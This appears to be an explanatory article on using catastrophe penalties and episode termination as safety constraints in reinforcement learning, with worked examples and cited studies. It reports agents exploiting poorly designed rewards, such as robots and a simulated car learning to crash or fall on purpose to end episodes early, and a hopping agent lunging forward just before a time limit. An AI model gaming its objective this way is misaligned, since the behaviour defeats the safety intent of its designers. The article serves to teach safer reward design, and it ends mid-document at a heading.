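# Large catastrophe penalties and episode termination as safety constraints in reinforcement learning

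## How a penalty or an early ending stands in for a safety rule

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. Some of these programs, such as those that control robots or self-driving cars, can do real harm on the way to a high score. To prevent a particular disaster, designers often subtract a very large number from the score when it happens (a catastrophe penalty), end the attempt, or episode, early so that the program can score nothing more, or do both, instead of writing a rule against the disaster. Each method takes only a line or two of code, but whether it keeps the program away from the disaster depends on everything else that goes into the score.

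### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state* (such as a robot's position and speed), picks an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The agent's *policy* is its method for choosing an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means averaged over many attempts, since most environments involve chance.

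Many tasks come in separate attempts, or *episodes*. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, which Murphy defines as a state that leads only back to itself and pays 0 from then on. The sum of rewards from some step t to the end of the episode is the *return*:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favors reaching the reward sooner. 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the episode ends at the next step. A designer who knows in advance how long the task will last can set γ to 1 and count every reward in full.

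Most methods in this field use *value estimates*, the agent's learned predictions of the return from a state or from an action in a state. An agent with good estimates can choose the action with the highest one. The agent could improve an estimate by waiting until the episode ends and comparing the prediction with the result, but it usually uses a quicker method called *bootstrapping*, which updates the estimate using the estimate of the next state. Suppose a robot estimates the value of its current state at 5, receives a reward of −0.1 for taking a step, and lands in a state with an estimated value of 6. Without discounting, the old estimate should move up towards 5.9. If the step ends in a terminal state, the algorithm uses 0 as the value of that state. With one-step updates, a large loss on the last step of an episode affects the estimates of earlier states only gradually, over many updates.

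The agent also has to *explore*, or try actions other than the one that currently looks best, to find out what they lead to. An agent that learns only from its own trials has no data on the penalty for falling until it falls. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated environments for research on this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training begins and may hit people working nearby.

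### Subtracting a number, or stopping the episode

A *catastrophe* here is an event that the designer wants never to happen, such as a fall or a collision. The *catastrophe penalty*, C, is subtracted once, on the step when the catastrophe happens, so the agent receives r − C instead of its usual reward r. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) write that a large penalty on failure is common practice, and that designers tend to treat it as a rule of thumb, without knowing under what conditions it ensures safety.

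Driving research also uses this approach. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) identify the simplest safety term as a fixed negative number for a collision and zero otherwise, and they cite a dozen works that use it. They criticize it for giving a low-speed bump the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They also find the hand-chosen number hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of all the other rewards.

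*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) distinguishes between subtracting a constant from the reward and replacing the reward with a negative constant. If a step would have earned a reward of 10 and the penalty is 5, the agent receives 5 for a violation under subtraction and −5 under replacement. With a penalty in the thousands, the difference hardly matters.

A penalty can be applied without ending the episode. In one standard textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the edge gives −100 and returns the agent to the start, but the episode continues. Another classic exercise ends the episode on failure but has no penalty. The agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets 1 point for every step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole drops. The only deterrent is the loss of the points the agent would have collected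 afterwards. If those points would have totaled 100, then without discounting the ending works like a penalty of 100.

An ending can also be partial. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, responds to the concern that stopping at every breach of every limit is too strict, because it impairs exploration and prevents the agent from learning to recover from a breach. Instead, a breach brings a probability, δ, of losing all later reward. The worse the breach, the higher δ, up to a maximum that the designer sets for each limit. The robot does not go back to its starting position, because the "ending" affects only how the return is calculated. In code, the designer multiplies the reward by 1 − δ and replaces the algorithm's yes-or-no flag for the end of the episode with δ. With δ at 0.2, the present reward and everything after it count for 80 per cent of what they otherwise would.

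*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this technique to catch and steady a tumbling object. One main reason for choosing it was that it accepts many limits in different units and requires tuning only the maximum probability for each. The method also checks for breaches at every step, so it penalizes a hard impact when it happens, and gentle handling in the rest of the episode cannot average it out.

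### A delivery robot

A small example lets us calculate these effects exactly. A delivery robot starts each episode at its dock. If it stays there, the episode ends with a return of 0. If it leaves, it receives a penalty of 0.1 per step, and a delivery earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. It can take the stairs, which require 10 steps and have a 1 in 100 chance of a fall, or the corridor, which requires 30 steps and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A fall always happens on the last step, so the robot still receives the step penalties for the whole route. The fall ends the episode with an additional penalty of C and no delivery reward.

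| Choice | Steps | Falls | Return when no fall happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | none | never | 0 |
| Stairs | 10 | 1 in 100 trips | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Corridor | 30 | 1 in 1,000 trips | 10 − 3 = 7 |

A time limit stops any episode that reaches 200 steps. This is a *truncation*, because the task would otherwise have continued. A delivery, a fall or a decision to stay at the dock is a *termination*, after which there is no more reward to collect. Both routes take well under 200 steps, so the limit only affects a partly trained robot that wanders. The example uses no discounting.

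The designer wants the robot to take the corridor, because a robot that never leaves its dock is useless and saving 20 steps does not justify ten times as many falls. But the stairs have the best figure in the last column. The table doesn't include the designer's preference, so the designer has to express it through the choice of C.

### Why the safety rule is only implicit

Training pushes the robot towards whichever policy has the largest expected sum of rewards, with no separate rule against falling. If that policy uses the corridor, the robot appears to be following a safety rule, but it will take the stairs if they have the larger expected sum, and no part of the training will have failed. Penalties and endings are therefore *implicit* constraints, because they produce safe behaviour only while that behaviour has the largest expected sum.

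A change that seems unrelated to safety can therefore make the agent unsafe. If someone doubles the penalty per step to make deliveries faster, the stairs' advantage on trips without a fall grows from 2 points to 4, and a fall penalty that used to be large enough may now be too small. OpenAI made a similar point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly, even after the fines.

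In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei treat choosing the size of the penalty as the central difficulty. A designer may know exactly what level of safety is acceptable but have no way to convert it into a penalty that can be checked before training. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may prevent the agent from learning anything. They add that even if a fixed penalty eventually produces a safe policy, that result does not show how many accidents happened during training.

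Other researchers are more hopeful that the reward alone can enforce safety. Because small penalties lead to unsafe behaviour and large ones can slow learning, *ROSARL* (2023) gives a formula for a penalty that minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states, and a way to estimate that penalty during training. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in systems without randomness, there is always a finite penalty that makes the best policy for the penalised task both safe and the best of the safe policies. Their proof covers the optimal policy once learning is over, so it does not answer the objection about accidents during training.

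More recently, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to the general practice in deep learning of adding a requirement to the objective with a fixed weight. A catastrophe penalty of C closely fits that description. If there is no discounting and a catastrophe can happen at most once in an episode, the penalty lowers the expected return by C times the probability of the catastrophe, so C is the weight. Finding an acceptable weight usually requires repeated training. In one of their experiments, which required removing half of a neural network's connections, the search took seven complete training runs.

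Sometimes no penalty weight gives the correct answer. In their smallest example, the goal is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε that lies between 0 and 1. The correct answer is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight c means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead. For every c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For every c above 1, it is at 0, which keeps sin x lower than necessary and gives the worst possible score on the task. At c = 1, the two endpoints tie. In the delivery robot example, a penalty that is neither too small nor too large does make the corridor the best choice, but nobody could have known that from the form of the reward.

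The alternative is to state the constraint separately from the reward. In the standard formulation, which Ray and colleagues recommended in 2019, the environment produces both a reward and a cost, and the agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most some threshold d. For the robot, the cost could be 1 for each fall and d could be one fall per 1,000 trips. This rules out always taking the stairs, whatever the step penalty or delivery reward. Many algorithms for this problem still use a penalty internally, but they raise it while the agent exceeds the threshold and lower it when the agent is safely below. The designer therefore sets the acceptable accident rate, and the algorithm searches for a penalty that achieves it. Ramirez and colleagues also stress accountability, since anyone can check a stated threshold and loosening it is a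 visible decision, whereas lowering C can pass for routine tuning. The designer must still define the catastrophe correctly, because a badly written cost function produces unwanted behaviour just as a badly written reward does. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a limit which holds on the training data may fail on new data, and that a penalty may suit a mere preference better. A fixed penalty still has the practical advantage of leaving a single quantity to maximise, which ordinary training software can do without modification, and this probably explains much of its popularity.

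## Deciding what ends an episode and what the ending is worth

Before choosing a penalty, a designer has to decide which events end the episode and what value the learning algorithm gives to what comes after. Most software uses a value of 0, which is usually not a neutral choice.

### The update on the last step

Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. A bootstrapping algorithm shifts its estimate for s towards a target:

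- If s′ is an ordinary state, the target is r + γ·V(s′), where V(s′) is the current estimate for s′.
- If s′ is terminal, the target is r alone, because the algorithm puts 0 in place of V(s′).

On the last step of the stairs, the delivery robot's target is −0.1 + 10 = 9.9 if it arrives and −0.1 − C if it falls. Even if C is 0, a robot that falls doesn't get the 10 points for the delivery.

This forfeited reward acts as a penalty, as it did for the balanced pole, but the designer doesn't choose its size, and it changes during training. Suppose the designer also ends the episode, with no penalty, whenever the robot bumps into a wall, and the robot hits one 10 steps from the customer. A trained robot would have gone on to earn 10 − 1 = 9, so it loses 9 when the episode ends. A half-trained robot that needs 60 more steps to find the customer would have earned 10 − 6 = 4, so it loses 4. A beginner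 that needs 150 more steps would have earned 10 − 15 = −5, so it avoids losing 5 and may learn to hit walls on purpose (termination-seeking). With a fixed penalty of 20 for the bump, the total deterrent would be 15 for the beginner, 24 for the half-trained robot and 29 for the trained one.

### Real endings and time limits

When a time limit stops the episode, the algorithm should not use 0 as the value of the next state, because the task would have continued. Suppose a partly trained robot wanders for most of an episode and makes its 200th step in the corridor. It estimates a value of 8.9 for the state it leaves and 9 for the state it enters. The correct target is −0.1 + 9 = 8.9, so the estimate does not change. If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the target is −0.1. An algorithm that moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the target will then lower it from 8.9 to 8.0,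 though nothing bad has happened.

When the robot passes through the same state earlier in an episode, the target is 8.9 again. If a third of its visits happen at the time limit, the estimate settles around 5.9, which is wrong for every visit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) attributes both poor policies and unstable training to these conflicting updates. The problem can be worse when an algorithm learns from stored experience, because how often time runs out depends on the policy, and old records come from earlier policies.

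Their remedy is to reset the environment at the time limit but keep V(s′) in the target. In a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

For years, standard software made this mistake easy. Gym, a widely used library of environments, returned a single "done" flag when an episode stopped for any reason, and recorded time limits in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a check of the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm in July 2022. Only one handled time limits correctly. Gym version 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, return two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because programmers would then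 have had no prompt to fix it. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target, which in the notation used here is:

target = r + γ·(1 − terminated)·V(s′)

"Terminated" is 1 at a real ending and 0 otherwise, including at a time limit.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task. If the robot's shift really ends after 200 steps and later deliveries are worthless, reaching the limit is a termination. The agent then needs to observe the remaining time, since the same position is worth less with 5 steps left than with 100.

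This choice affects safety, because an agent that optimises for a fixed period has no incentive to avoid bad outcomes afterwards. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper a 300-step limit and showed it the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance even though it would fall after the limit. Another of their tasks puts a car in a slow queue, where the only reward is 1 for reaching an exit nine places ahead. Waiting moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of a collision, which ends the episode without a penalty. If the car is one place from the exit and has plenty of time, waiting almost always succeeds, while overtaking until the car exits or crashes succeeds 8 times in 9. With one step left, waiting succeeds half the time and overtaking 80 per cent of the time. The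 best policy becomes more dangerous as time runs out, because a collision forfeits less expected reward. A designer whose robot will keep working past the training limit should therefore code that limit as a truncation. If the deadline is real, the designer should not rely on forfeited reward alone to prevent collisions near it.

The opposite mistake is to code a catastrophe as a truncation. The agent still receives any explicit penalty, but the target also includes V(s′), as if the robot could carry on. The agent never acts from that state, so the estimate of its value may never be corrected. Farama Foundation's documentation gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, on the grounds that the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. That is reasonable if a technician carries the robot back to the middle of the room. But if the boundary is there to keep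 the robot away from a stairwell, crossing it should count as a termination. Otherwise, the loss of future reward will not deter the robot.

### What an ending is worth

Terminal states belong to a wider class, *absorbing states*, which the agent can never leave but which need not pay 0. If such a state pays r_end at every step forever, its value is:

V_end = r_end + γ·r_end + γ²·r_end + … = r_end / (1 − γ)

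With γ at 0.99, a reward of −1 per step forever has a discounted sum of −100. If these rewards begin on the step after the catastrophe, they lower the target by 0.99 × 100 = 99, exactly as a one-off penalty of C = 99 would. The designer can use either form, but the effect of the per-step form depends heavily on the discount factor. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the same −1 per step equivalent to a one-off penalty of 999. Without discounting, as in the delivery example, the sum is infinite unless something limits the number of penalized steps.

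The formula also shows why 0 is rarely neutral. If ordinary steps pay positive rewards, 0 is worse than carrying on, and if they pay negative rewards, it may be better. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, compared three treatments of the last step:

- use 0 for the value after the ending, as most software does;
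- keep V(s′), as though the episode had continued;
- keep V(s′) but subtract a correction that is never negative.

The correction in the third treatment is larger when the values around the ending are still changing and smaller when the agent has settled into a steady state. Kobayashi describes its design as heuristic.

One test was to balance a simulated double pendulum, first with its usual positive rewards and then with 10 subtracted from the reward at every step, which made all the rewards negative. With one learning algorithm, valuing the ending at the usual 0 gave average scores of 8,662 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. Keeping V(s′) gave 9,357 and 6,443, and the corrected version gave 9,358 and 8,132. With a second algorithm, keeping V(s′) scored only 1,031 even with positive rewards, so how well it worked depended on the algorithm.

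Kobayashi also trained a real robot with five motorised joints to swing from a bar, ending the episode if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. The rewards were always negative and did not depend on current. When the ending was given a value of 0, the robot learned to trip the limit as fast as possible. When the algorithm kept V(s′), the robot kept tripping the limit, since neither the reward nor the target penalised it. The robot learned to swing only with the corrected version. Each method had just three training runs, but the results match what follows from the update rule. A designer who already knows which endings are catastrophes can get a similar effect more directly by coding them as terminations and subtracting a suitable C.

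### Where to end the episode

The simplest place to end an episode is at the catastrophe, when the delivery robot hits the floor. The designer doesn't have to predict anything, and the agent can experience every state that leads up to the fall. But the agent has to fall each time to receive the penalty, which may arrive long after the mistake that caused the fall. If the time to failure, H, is 20 steps and γ is 0.99, a penalty C is worth only 0.82·C when the fall becomes unavoidable.

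The designer could instead end the episode at the first irrecoverable state, perhaps when a wheel goes over the edge of a stair. The agent loses no chance to save itself, and the penalty comes closer to the mistake. But this state is hard to identify, because whether a tilting robot can still recover depends on its speed, load and motor strength. A designer who could calculate this exactly would already have much of a safe controller.

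Designers often end an episode at a measurable limit, set with a margin before the actual failure. Hopper's episode ends when its height drops below 0.7 metres, before its body reaches the ground. For the delivery robot, the limit might be a tilt of 15 degrees. This limit can prevent many real falls in training, but it also ends episodes in which the robot could have recovered, and the robot gets no practice at recovering from larger tilts. If the corridor has a ramp that tilts the robot by 16 degrees, the robot can never make a delivery by that route.

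A designer who changes when episodes end must also change when the penalty applies. If episodes end at 15 degrees of tilt but the code subtracts C only when the robot hits the floor, the robot never reaches the floor in training and the code never subtracts C. The only remaining deterrent to tilting is the reward the robot loses when the episode ends early.

Strict limits can prevent learning altogether when a robot has many of them. The *CaT* experiments with Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, included a version that cut off all future reward whenever the robot broke any limit (an early-terminated decision process). This version earned a reward of 0, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so receives no useful feedback about walking or staying within the limits.

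### Constraints as Terminations

CaT, short for Constraints as Terminations, avoids this with the partial endings described earlier. Its formula for δ, the probability of losing all later reward, is:

δ = the largest value, over all limits i, of pᵢ · min(1, cᵢ / mᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it is within the limit. The designer sets pᵢ, the highest probability that this limit can produce. The scale mᵢ is a moving average of the worst recent breaches, which the algorithm updates after each batch of experience:

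mᵢ ← τ·mᵢ + (1 − τ)·(worst breach of limit i in the batch)

τ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher τ makes the scale change more slowly. Dividing by mᵢ turns forces, angles and speeds into fractions that the algorithm can compare. Because δ uses the largest term and not the sum, breaking several limits at once does not add up to an overwhelming penalty.

Solo-12 has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres on each joint. If a joint applies 3.6, a breach of 0.6, while m is 1.2 and p is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125. If the robot improves until its worst breaches are around 0.6, m falls to that level and the same breach gives a δ of 0.25. Using a moving average for m therefore keeps δ from fading as breaches become smaller.

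Putting δ into the reward and the termination flag, as described earlier, changes the one-step target to:

target = (1 − δ)·(r + γ·V(s′))

This is the ordinary update when δ is 0, but when δ is 1 the target is 0, and the agent loses even the reward for the current step. The method assumes that rewards are nonnegative or that the designer adds a constant to make them nonnegative. Otherwise the quantity in the second bracket could be negative, and a breach would then raise the target. When combining CaT with a catastrophe penalty, the designer should subtract C from r after the scaling. If the code subtracts C before the scaling, a larger δ shrinks the penalty, and a δ of 1 removes it.

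CaT is still an implicit constraint. With δ at 0.05, a single breach is worthwhile if it raises the reward from that step onwards by more than about 5 per cent, and with δ at 0.25 the gain has to exceed 33 per cent. For most limits on Solo-12, the designers raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore early and face stricter enforcement later. They set p to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive force on the feet, but even there δ reaches 1 only when a breach is as large as the moving average.

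With more than 60 limits to respect, Solo-12 learned to walk on flat ground in simulation. The table shows averages over four training runs.

| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End all future reward at any breach | 0 | not applicable |
| CaT's formula with p = 1 for every limit | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, a more complex constrained method | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

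The second row shows that scaling δ by the size of the breach was not enough for the robot to learn. It also needed low maximum probabilities for most of its limits. The comparison with N-P3O is less conclusive, because the CaT paper used its own version of that method and had to turn some of the limits into rewards to get it to learn.

The team then tested policies trained in simulation on the real robot, using stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Averaged over 40 attempts at each obstacle, the robot succeeded 79 per cent of the time and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. It often refused to cross the stairs sideways, where it succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of attempts. A second version also made following the commanded speed a constraint, so that standing still also reduced future reward. With this change, success on the sideways stairs rose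 to 85 per cent and the overall average to 91 per cent, but time over the torque limit rose to 1.7 per cent.

### When one scale covers two phases

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* identifies a weakness in CaT's moving average. In its simulated task, a spacecraft approaches a tumbling object, grips it between two arms and brings it to rest. The spacecraft's body should move at no more than 0.01 metres per second during the grip, but it has to travel at about 0.1 during the approach. If the tight limit applies throughout, every approach exceeds it by about 0.09, and the scale m settles near that value. A drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 during the grip then counts as only 0.01 / 0.09, or about 0.11. With p at 0.25, δ is about 0.03, which is too little to discourage a movement that threatens the grip.

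The remedy is to use two limits, each with its own scale. A loose limit of 0.08 always applies, and the tight limit of 0.01 applies only during contact. The approach no longer affects the tight limit's scale, so the same drift now counts as nearly 1. With p at 0.5, δ is about 0.5. Doubling p accounts for a factor of two in that increase, and the separate scale accounts for a factor of about nine.

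The full design succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. A version that switched between the same two limits at contact but kept a single scale succeeded in 23.8 per cent. That version completed every approach and gripped the object every time, but it could not reduce the motion enough afterwards, which is the failure the explanation predicts. The comparison would be stronger with several training runs of each design, because the reported results appear to come from one trained policy per design.

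Splitting the limits also prevents an ending that the agent cannot avoid. The object starts out tumbling much faster than the final limit allows, and the spacecraft cannot slow it until contact. If that limit applied from the first step, it would cut the reward throughout the approach. Several other limits include wide margins. For example, the joint torque limit is 5 newton-metres, although the motors can produce 13 or 39, depending on the joint. A collision with the spacecraft's body is the only breach for which p is 1, and it also ends the episode outright. No collisions happened in the 1,000 trials, but the method does not guarantee that none will.

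### When an outside observer ends the episode

Sometimes a person decides when to stop, and the designer cannot write down the rule. A passenger may take over from a self-driving car after several uncomfortable manoeuvres, none of which would have been enough alone. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer who adds up hidden costs as the agent acts. The probability of stopping at each step is:

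1 / (1 + exp(b − total cost so far))

The constant b sets how much total cost the observer tolerates. If b is 6, the probability of stopping is about 0.25 per cent at a total cost of 0, 12 per cent at 4 and 50 per cent at 6. After a stop, the agent receives a reward of 0 for the rest of the episode. The risk of a stop depends on earlier behaviour, so it can't be predicted from the agent's current position alone. The same is true when a real deadline is approaching.

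The agent therefore estimates the hidden costs from both the steps where the observer lets it continue and the step where the observer stops it. It adds the estimated total to its description of the state and multiplies future reward by its estimated chance of being allowed to continue. CaT uses 1 − δ in a similar way, but its designer writes the limits, while this agent has to infer them.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method in a driving game where the agent earned rewards for overtaking. In one version, five people watched recorded driving and stopped it when they felt continual discomfort. A model trained on 512 of these stops then acted as the observer. The new method earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 7.4 for a standard algorithm with a fixed penalty for being stopped and 4.9 without the penalty. Also subtracting the estimated costs at every step raised the new method's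 average to 11.8, but doing so in another version of the game, with artificial costs, lowered it from 8.7 to 6. These figures measure reward collected before the observer intervened and do not directly measure how often the agent did something that passengers disliked. The agent also has no reason to avoid a danger that the observer fails to notice.

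## Setting ordinary rewards so that ending early does not pay

If every step gives a negative reward, an agent that cannot yet do its task loses less by ending the episode than by continuing, and a catastrophe is often the quickest way to end it. A designer can check for this incentive with a short calculation before training.

### The condition for termination-seeking

Suppose each step costs c and the agent knows no way to earn a reward. As in an absorbing state, going on forever costs c/(1 − γ), while ending the episode now costs C. The agent therefore does better to stop when

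C < c / (1 − γ)

If only N steps remain before a real deadline, the right-hand side shrinks to c·(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), or c·N without discounting. The agent also has less reason to stop if it expects positive rewards from continuing. In general, stopping is better when −C is greater than the expected return from continuing.

Before it has learned to deliver, the delivery robot may leave the dock and reach the top of the stairs, where it could throw itself down in one step. Wandering for 200 steps gives a total reward of −20, while throwing itself down gives −(0.1 + C), so an immediate fall is better for any C below 19.9. A penalty of 15 is therefore too small to discourage the fall, even though it is larger than the delivery reward of 10. Staying at the dock gives 0, which is better than either, so the robot may instead learn never to leave, which is safer but no more useful.

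A trained robot has no incentive to fall early, because continuing down the corridor earns it 7. But a robot that falls immediately never reaches a customer, so it gets no experience that would raise its estimate of the value of continuing. Bad behavior from early in training can therefore become permanent.

The figure of 20 includes only the step penalties within one episode. Because the time limit is a truncation, the value estimates also include the penalties for the wandering that would have followed. The discounted total is 10 with γ = 0.99 and 100 with γ = 0.999. Without discounting, the total has no upper bound, so no fixed C is large enough for a robot that expects to wander forever.

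### Adding a constant to every reward

The obvious repair, making the reward for each step positive, can lead the robot to delay delivery or never deliver at all. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 to the reward for every step, so that a step now earns 0.1. Delivering by the stairs earns 11, delivering by the corridor earns 13, and wandering to the time limit earns 20, so the robot never delivers. If it can observe the clock, it can earn 30 by wandering and then delivering on step 200.

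In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to the reward at every step would not change how policies rank, because every policy's return would rise by the same b/(1 − γ). In a task that can end, the increase depends on how long the episode lasts. Without discounting, an extra 0.2 per step adds 6 to the return for taking the corridor and 40 to the return for wandering. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that adding a constant is harmless if, from any given state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Tasks that never end meet this condition, as do tasks with a fixed number of steps.

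Subtracting 10 from every reward in Kobayashi's pendulum test changed the best policy, because the episode ends when the pendulum falls. After the subtraction, the agent loses a little reward on every step that it keeps the pendulum balanced, and it can stop the losses by letting the pendulum fall. Kobayashi wrote that the subtraction should not change the best policy, but the score of 36, which corresponds to about four steps of balancing, was close to the best possible under the changed rewards.

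Kobayashi relied on a theorem about *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, except for an amount that is the same for every policy. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tasks that can end need a further condition, and the standard one is that Φ is 0 in every terminal state.

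The theorem shows what is required to add a constant b to the reward on every ordinary step without changing which policies are optimal. If Φ is −b/(1 − γ) in every nonterminal state and 0 in terminal states, the shaping term adds b on each ordinary step and 0 − Φ(s), or b/(1 − γ), on the final step. With b = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the agent must receive an extra 20 on its last step, which is the discounted total of the bonuses it would have collected by continuing forever. Code that only adds 0.2 to each step leaves out this final addition.

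### When the reward is learned

The same fault appears when an algorithm learns the reward from people, and the designer may never see the constant that causes it. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert's demonstrations, and the algorithm converts D into the agent's reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), can only give positive rewards, and another, log D, can only give negative ones. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) pointed out that terminal states implicitly get 0 under either formula. The choice of formula can therefore make the agent prefer long or short episodes regardless of what the expert did.

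Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tasks in *DERAIL* to isolate this bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or leave through a third state that ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in one task, so the agent should stay as long as possible, and −1 in the other, so it should leave at once. They ran each algorithm 15 times, for 500,000 steps per run, with demonstrations from an optimal expert.

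Two of the three GAIL implementations matched the expert when continuing the episode was correct, but did worse than random behaviour when ending it was correct. The third showed the reverse pattern. A designer who had tried only one of the tasks could have mistaken a bias toward continuing or ending episodes for skill.

Freire and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Some runs reached expert level and others were no better than random. All the clips had the same length and every state had the same reward, so the comparisons provided no information and the learned reward kept its random starting values. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a related problem, in which adding a constant to what the algorithm learns does not change how well it fits the comparisons but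 can change whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy is to extend each finished episode with endless transitions that have zero reward, which gives the algorithm a fixed reference point.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out how strong the pull towards long episodes can be. Imagine a perfect discriminator that pays R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, finishing earns R once. The agent could instead alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever, which earns:

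γ·R + γ³·R + γ⁵·R + … = R·γ / (1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618. With γ at 0.99, it is about 50 times as much.

The proposed remedy is a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. This reward is positive when an action looks like the expert's and negative when it does not. If a wrong action now gives a reward of −R and a right one gives R, alternating between them, starting with the wrong one, has a discounted return of −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is better. Crashing early is also worse than copying the expert, because it replaces a positive reward with a negative one.

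The formulas were tested in five small grid worlds. Episodes in the first two end only on success. In the other three, they can also end in failure, when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Choose the red door of four | Open red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
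|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, with no information from the expert | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the terminal state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The third row shows that a good score can be misleading. With a constant reward of about −0.69 per step, the agent learned nothing from the expert but still solved the empty room every time, because the goal was the only exit. With four doors to choose from, it tended to open the nearest. The neutral formula did best, but it led the always-negative one by 4 to 12 points in the last three tasks, a modest margin for three runs. Its derivation also assumes a perfect discriminator and an expert that never goes in circles.

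### A car that learns to crash

Rewards written by hand can fail in the same way. *Reward Redesign*, one developer's account of a traffic simulation, describes a program that learned to drive a car on a ring road. The program lost points for straying from the target speed, keeping the wrong distance from the car ahead and accelerating hard. These penalties came to about 0.5 per step, or 2,500 over a full episode of 5,000 steps, while the penalty for a crash was 1. By crashing at step 100, the car avoided losing about another 2,450. Even with γ at 0.99, the remaining discounted penalties would total 0.5/0.01 = 50, or 50 times the crash penalty.

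At first the simulator's own collision avoidance hid the problem by overriding the program's commands in 99.1 per cent of steps. After the developer switched it off, the car learned to crash early. Neither an emergency brake with a lookahead of a tenth of a second nor a filter on unsafe accelerations prevented this.

The developer then designed a new reward:

reward = max(J_max − J, 0) / J_max

J is the total loss on a step and J_max is the largest it can be. Good driving gets a reward close to 1 on each step and the worst driving gets 0. A crash also gets 0, and the car loses all the rewards it could have collected afterward. The developer reports that the acceleration filter works with the new reward, but the redesign also turned the simulator's collision avoidance back on, so the effect of the reward alone is unknown. This is one person's description of one project, though the reward formula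 would create the same incentive in any simulator. Positive rewards suit this task because a ring road has no finish line that the car could delay reaching to collect more reward.

An agent can also end an episode by declaring its work finished. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an image generator could revise its picture over several rounds or declare it done. At first it lost 0.5 for declaring a wrong picture done and gained nothing extra for a right one. Adding a bonus for correct declarations and a penalty for editing an already correct picture lowered the confidence at which stopping broke even from 100 to 50 per cent. Final accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and in 112 of the 116 remaining failures the model had declared a wrong picture done. The comparison used a single random seed, so the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence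 than the pattern of failures.

### Agents for which death is worth 0

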